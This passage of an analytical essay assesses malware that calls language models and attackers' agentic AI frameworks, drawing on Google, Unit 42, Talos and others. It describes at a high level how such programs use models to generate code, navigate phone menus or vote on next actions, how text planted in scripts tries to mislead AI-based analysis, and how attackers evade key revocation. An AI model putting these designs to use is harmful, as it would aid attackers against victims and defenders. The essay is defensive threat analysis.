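Language models have been even less useful to some other malware. Unit 42 analysed a program that steals browser data and calls GPT-3.5-Turbo for several purposes. In one call, it requests the name of an evasion technique, which it logs but never applies. In another, it requests a pause length between one and five seconds. The program nonetheless logs that its AI integration is fully operational. Unit 42 called this "AI theater" and said the calls only create noise that defenders are likely to notice.

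Another program in the same analysis makes better use of a model. It sends GPT-4 a description of the infected computer to check whether it is safe to install Sliver, an open-source hacking tool. In one logged run, GPT-4 advised against it because monitoring software was present. Malware normally makes this check with a fixed list of programs to avoid, which an analyst can read. When a model makes the decision, the analyst may not be able to tell what the attacker is avoiding. The program still has all the weaknesses of a hosted model, but here the model makes a decision that is difficult to code in advance.

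### How far attackers can fix the weaknesses

John Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, conceded to O'Flaherty that most of the malware was experimental, but called it "a step forward from hypothetical" and expected it to become practical before long. Netskope's result with GPT-5 supports him on the quality of the code. Some sceptics had also allowed for improvement. Ruben Boonen of IBM, who had seen nothing in BlackMamba that would succeed against his clients, told Kosinski that if models kept improving at the same rate, they would eventually need to be taken more seriously. Hutchins disagreed in 2026, predicting that models would "cap out" before they could replace a human operator. His argument about behavioural detection does not depend on that forecast, which is the weakest part of his case.

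Kosinski also quotes Golo Mühr, another IBM analyst, who expected AI to become common in malware once it was common in ordinary software. Citing IBM's X-Force Threat Intelligence Index, Kosinski adds that ransomware similarly became widespread only after companies had fully adopted Microsoft's Active Directory, which manages the users and computers on a network. If Mühr is right, calls to a model will also stand out less, because more legitimate programs will make them.

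Attackers can get around revoked keys by building several into the malware or replacing them regularly, and the trade in stolen access makes this cheap. But if malware already on a victim's machine gets a replacement key from the attacker's server, defenders can look for that server and block it, and the malware loses much of the cover it had from using a respectable AI service.

Attackers who run the model themselves don't need a provider. But if they run it on their own server, as PROMPTLOCK's design allows, the malware still depends on an address that defenders can block. Running the model on the victim's machine would avoid this too, but the malware would have to bring a large file and find enough computing power to use it. Unit 42 saw attackers having "significant challenges" with this and knew of no case outside the laboratory. Better small models would help attackers do this more than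 better large ones would.

### Incentives to use it, and to write about it

Criminals may not want the technique even if it can be made to work. *Beyond the Hype*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, argues that cybercriminals tend to innovate when they have to, and more often in their business models than in their technology. Gee gave an example of why they rarely have to: attackers still shut down large companies for months after phoning a service desk and asking for a new password. This reasoning fits ransomware gangs well, but it fits APT28 less well because a state intelligence service can experiment without an immediate return.

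Andy Piazza, who directs threat intelligence at Unit 42, thinks the demand for news about AI has distorted perceptions of the threat. In Unit 42's *AI, Automation and Attacks*, he says that AI-enabled campaigns appear more prominent in the media than they are among actual threats. He acknowledges that malware that calls a model exists, but says it has had no major impact so far. His colleague Richard Emerson agrees that AI has not created fundamentally new ways of attacking, but he is more worried about speed and expects autonomous systems to outpace human defenders eventually. Both based their judgments on incidents that their company could see. SentinelOne's *LLMs & Ransomware* also concludes that language models speed up attackers' work without revolutionizing it, but says that researchers' understanding of how attackers use them is "severely limited".

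Hutchins accused executives of promoting AI malware to sell AI security products. Google sells security products, so the suspicion is fair, and it also has an interest in protecting Gemini's reputation. When the report came out, GTIG's Billy Leonard said that safeguards had driven many attackers from mainstream models to underground ones. Three months later, GTIG found that Xanthorox, an underground product, ran partly on Gemini.

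But most of the critics work for security companies too, and those companies can also use reassurance to sell products. Unit 42's finding that existing detection is enough appears alongside a list of Palo Alto Networks products that provide such detection. Hutchins works for Expel, which sells threat detection and has reason to tell customers that detection works. RUSI doesn't sell security products, so its scepticism is harder to attribute to a sales motive.

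## What the following year showed on the disputed points

### Whether the malware spread

Ryan Fetterman, a researcher at Talos, Cisco's threat research team, expected a boom in AI-enabled malware when he read about PROMPTSTEAL in July 2025. About a year later he reviewed the publicly documented cases and found far fewer than expected. TechSpot's *Researchers found malware that uses four different AI chatbots to run itself* (2026) reports that he counted roughly nine named families, some of them research prototypes. Google's report had already described five, so other publications had not added many.

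*Introducing CAIRN* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a toolkit Fetterman built to find unpublished cases. CAIRN looks for prompts and API keys, as the search that uncovered MalTerminal did, and for other traces of AI use, such as the addresses of model providers. It is fast because it searches only information about files, including their text and their behaviour in a test environment, and never downloads or runs the malware. It also separates files that merely contain AI-related text from those with a combination of traces that suggests the program uses AI in an attack.

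According to TechSpot, Fetterman found about 20 further examples while developing CAIRN, so published reports had missed many. These examples can't be added to the count of nine families, because several may belong to one family. Talos also defines AI-integrated malware broadly enough to include programs that steal AI credentials or try to mislead AI-based defences. Neither count measures how many computers the malware infected.

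The clearest evidence that attackers copied a technique in Google's report concerns FRUITSHELL, which does not query a model. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, found FRUITSHELL's misleading text, word for word, in nine other scripts from at least four actors. Talos has collected 84 samples, in four families, that try to influence AI-based analysis in this way. Adding a few lines of text takes almost no effort, which probably explains why others copied it. In tests, the best versions swayed the result in the attacker's favour only about 35 per cent of the time. The text also has to stay readable for the model, so defenders can search for it.

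Unit 42's study of 405 samples seems to show that hardly any AI malware reached victims. Its researchers looked for each file in records from computers protected by Palo Alto Networks and found only 12 of them (3.0 per cent). They concluded that the rest were overwhelmingly proofs of concept, security tests and uploads by researchers. Some of the ransomware, for example, demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody could retrieve the money. Other samples were set up to attack only the computer they ran on or a private network.

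The 12 files belonged to five families, and Unit 42 does not describe any of them as querying a model:

| Family | Files | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|
| FunkSec, ransomware | 8 | Several researchers think a language model wrote part of it |
| Recipe Lister, a fake recipe app that installs a backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a "trojanized AI application" |
| Oyster, a backdoor in a fake Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 links such installers to AI-written code |
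| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Earlier reporting described the infection chain as AI-enabled |
| A malicious Windows program library | 1 | Attackers delivered it alongside AI-branded lures |

The study's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its list of files has eight, which is the number needed to reach 12.

The 3 per cent figure is weak evidence about the malware in Google's report. Unit 42 published it in August 2026, but the endpoint records run only from December 2024 to June 2025. GTIG identified PROMPTFLUX in the last month of that period, and PROMPTSTEAL, QUIETVAULT and PROMPTLOCK became known later. The researchers also collected samples so broadly that they included cryptocurrency miners that merely had "ChatGPT" in the file name. A narrower collection could have produced a higher or lower percentage.

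The figure is also a share of files, so it doesn't show the number of victims. Recipe Lister counts as one file out of 405, yet it turned up at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 identified samples by their hashes, fingerprints that change completely if a single byte of the file changes. A search for known hashes would miss a new variant, which is a particular problem with malware meant to rewrite itself.

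The study is more useful as a warning about VirusTotal. If most supposed AI malware there comes from researchers and testers, a new sample is weak evidence that anyone is under attack. This applies to PROMPTFLUX and many of the samples CAIRN finds, but not to PROMPTSTEAL or QUIETVAULT, which investigators traced to real victims.

Endpoint records from after June 2025 could settle how far the technique spread. Several security companies would have to count the computers on which malware sent a request to a language model and used the reply, excluding programs that only use an AI brand's name.

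### Whether the technique improved or evaded detection

A rare technique could still be dangerous if it worked well. In 2026 researchers described three designs that used the model for more than PROMPTSTEAL did. PROMPTSTEAL used it only to turn fixed English requests into Windows commands.

#### HONESTCUE

Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) first saw HONESTCUE in September 2025 and described it the following February. HONESTCUE is a downloader, a program that fetches and starts other malware. It sends Gemini a fixed request for C# code, then compiles the reply and runs it in memory. The generated code does the downloading and is never written to disk. GTIG thinks the malware's author wanted to evade both file scanning and network-based detection.

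This goes further than PROMPTFLUX, whose samples recorded Gemini's answers without using them. But any competent malware author can write code that downloads and starts a program.

GTIG reported no victims. One VirusTotal account had submitted all the samples, many of which differed only slightly, perhaps because the developer was testing them against antivirus engines. GTIG attributed them to a single person or small group with modest skills, probably still at the proof-of-concept stage. In its May 2026 report, GTIG instead wrote that HONESTCUE queries Gemini for ways to obfuscate VBScript, which sounds more like PROMPTFLUX. The February account is probably more reliable because it is based on a detailed analysis of the samples.

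#### PROMPTSPY

PROMPTSPY is an Android backdoor, a program that gives an attacker continuing access to a phone. ESET discovered it and reported that it kept itself running by using Gemini to navigate the phone's menus and pin itself in the list of recent apps. Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) later found that the design was more general. The malware sends Gemini a goal and a structured description of what is on the screen. Gemini returns an action and a position, and the malware carries out the tap or swipe. Because the goal is separate from the fixed instructions, GTIG believes the author meant PROMPTSPY to handle several kinds of task.

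The model's task here is hard to program in advance because menus differ between phone makers and Android versions, so a fixed list of positions to tap would often fail. If Google revokes PROMPTSPY's Gemini key, its operators can send it a new one through their command-and-control server. Some of its other tricks need no model, such as covering the "Uninstall" button with an invisible layer that intercepts the user's taps.

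GTIG's analysis does not mention any victims. Google disabled the attacker's accounts and other assets and found no apps containing PROMPTSPY on Google Play. Its absence there is only mildly reassuring, because people can install Android apps from elsewhere. Google says Android's built-in protection blocks known versions of the malware. The level of engineering suggests that the malware's author wanted a working product, but doesn't show that anyone used it successfully.

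#### CLOSEDQUORUM

CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos found with CAIRN, gives models the most control. *The Closed Quorum* (Fetterman, 2026) describes a Windows program intended to steal passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. It asks up to four models (DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini) what to do next and takes the action that most of them choose. The program has no built-in way for a person to give it orders once it is running. *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (Markovic, 2026) explains that the models pick from a fixed menu of actions, which includes stealing data and making the malware survive a restart. If the vote is tied, the program follows DeepSeek's choice.

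Fetterman's main concern is that such malware can keep working while the attacker is asleep or busy with other victims. But ordinary malware can also run through a list of actions unattended, and CLOSEDQUORUM's models only choose among functions the author has already written. The models are useful only if their choices work better than a fixed order, and nobody has published a test of this. Using four providers makes the malware harder to disable, since it can continue after one of them revokes its key, but a single program contacting four AI services should look odd on most networks.

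Talos has not confirmed any use of the program against real targets. The publicly available build contains placeholder API keys and a dummy address for sending out data, so Fetterman worked out the design by reading the code and never saw the whole process work. Traces in the program connect its developer to posts about card fraud on criminal forums, which makes it less likely that the program is an academic prototype. According to the notes for *Your AI Malware Experiments Are Showing*, an episode of the Beers with Talos podcast in which Fetterman discusses the program, putting AI in malware is easier than establishing whether it works.

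#### Existing defences

Unit 42 claims that existing defences are enough because AI does not help malware evade detection. All 12 files on protected computers set off alerts. Recipe Lister also supports the argument for behavioural detection. A valid-looking code signature at first hid it from file scanning, but the security software flagged the signer as unusual for the organisation and the file as probably packed or encrypted.

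None of those 12 files is known to have generated code or chosen actions with a model on the victim's machine, so the researchers did not test the defences against designs like these three. The files were also all Windows programs, which excludes PROMPTSPY. The researchers could only include malware already recognised as malicious, so the perfect score doesn't rule out samples that nobody noticed.

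Unit 42's reasoning is still fairly convincing for HONESTCUE, which has to download and start a program, and for CLOSEDQUORUM, which has to collect passwords. It is less convincing for PROMPTSPY, which taps through menus much as a user would. Even so, a defender might spot an app that reads other apps' screens and sends the contents to an AI service.

Researchers could test whether the technique helps by making a second version of one of these programs, with fixed code in place of the model, and running both versions many times against the same up-to-date security products. If the version with the model succeeded clearly more often, the sceptics would be wrong about its value.

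### Whether malware was the place to look

Google's November 2025 report led with malware that connects to a model, but most of the progress that researchers reported in 2026 was in attacks where the attacker keeps the model on their own side and uses it to prepare or run the attack. In these attacks, the victim's computer never contacts an AI service, and the malware contains no API key or prompt for defenders to find. The attacker can also correct a faulty answer before it harms the operation.

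In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had not yet seen state-backed hackers achieve "breakthrough capabilities that fundamentally alter the threat landscape", but it had found closer links between hackers' requests to Gemini and their attacks. For example, a group that Google calls UNC6418 used Gemini to look for email addresses and account credentials, and soon afterwards targeted all those accounts in a phishing campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

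In May GTIG reported the first zero-day exploit that it believed someone had developed with AI. A zero-day exploit attacks a software flaw that the maker does not yet know about. Criminals planned to use this one on a large scale to get past two-factor authentication, the second login check, in a popular open-source administration tool, though they would still have needed valid passwords. GTIG told the maker about the flaw and thinks this may have prevented the attack.

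GTIG had "high confidence" that a model had helped both find the flaw and write the exploit. The script contained textbook-style explanations and a severity score that the model had apparently invented. These are good signs that a model wrote the script, but they reveal less about who found the flaw. GTIG attributed the discovery to a model partly because of the type of error. A programmer had built in a mistaken assumption about whom to trust, and GTIG argues that language models notice such errors better than traditional scanning tools do. This argument is plausible, but it is weaker evidence than the features of the script.

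Attackers also used models to disguise malware before sending it out. Google Threat Intelligence Group described two families, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, that suspected Russian attackers used against Ukrainian organisations. Both hide their purpose among large amounts of harmless code, probably written by a model. LONGSTREAM, for example, checks the computer's daylight-saving setting in 32 places. These attackers obtained the disguise in advance, so they did not need a working connection to a model, unlike PROMPTFLUX, which was meant to get its disguise from Gemini every hour.

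IBM found a ransomware group using AI-generated malware called Slopoly. Its researchers called such malware "relatively unspectacular" but thought that AI had greatly shortened development. Cisco Talos studied traces attackers left of their work with AI and found that results depended heavily on existing skill. Beginners could produce malicious programs, though with limited success, while experts built sophisticated ones. This partly supports GTIG's claim that AI lowers the barrier to entry but suggests that skilled attackers gain more.

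#### Agentic attack frameworks

The larger change in 2026 was the use of agentic attack frameworks, software in which a model plans and carries out several steps of an intrusion with hacking tools. In February GTIG had seen a Chinese group, APT31, try out one such framework, Hexstrike, while asking Gemini to analyse possible weaknesses in American targets. By May it had found a suspected Chinese actor using Hexstrike and another framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology company and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Hexstrike stored information about the targets and used it to choose the next tool, while Strix looked for vulnerabilities and verified them. GTIG did not report that the actor broke into either target, so the case shows automated reconnaissance but not a successful autonomous attack.

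Anthropic, which makes Claude, reached a similar view from misuse it had investigated over a year. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) matched attackers' actions to MITRE ATT&CK's catalogue of techniques. All 13,873 observations fitted an existing category, but the catalogue had no entry for what distinguished the most dangerous attackers. According to Anthropic, these attackers had AI coordinate whole attacks, adapt to changing circumstances and carry out steps without a person intervening. If that is right, a list of techniques or malware families will miss much of what AI adds, because each step looks familiar and AI changes who directs the steps and how fast. A model provider is well placed to see this, but it sees attackers' requests more clearly than what happened to their victims.

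In autumn 2026 Google described such frameworks in live intrusions. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), which Google published with its incident-response company Mandiant on 30 October, gives advice on "machine-speed intrusions" by attackers using ARTEX and similar penetration-testing frameworks. A day earlier, Raghuprasad (2026) reported in *NIK C2* that Talos had found a new command-and-control framework with built-in AI in the wild. On 16 November Google Threat Intelligence Group wrote that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompts to autonomous frameworks in which several AI agents work together.

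Google had a commercial interest here too. Its *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) presents the shift to autonomous attacks alongside Google AI Threat Defense, a product that uses Gemini. But Anthropic had described the same trend five months earlier, based on its own investigations, so Google isn't the only source for the claim.

These findings support Google's broad forecast that attackers would use AI much more, but they make the November 2025 report's emphasis on malware look misplaced. The two uses overlap, though. PROMPTSPY, like an agentic framework, repeatedly sends a model a description of the current situation and carries out the action it returns, and GTIG treats both as part of the same shift towards autonomy.

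Investigators could settle where AI matters most by examining a large, representative set of successful intrusions from the same period. For each one, they would have to determine whether the attacker used a model, whether it ran inside the malware or on the attacker's side, and how much longer the attack would have taken without it. They would need attackers' logs as well as evidence from victims, because a model on the attacker's side may leave no trace on the victim's network.
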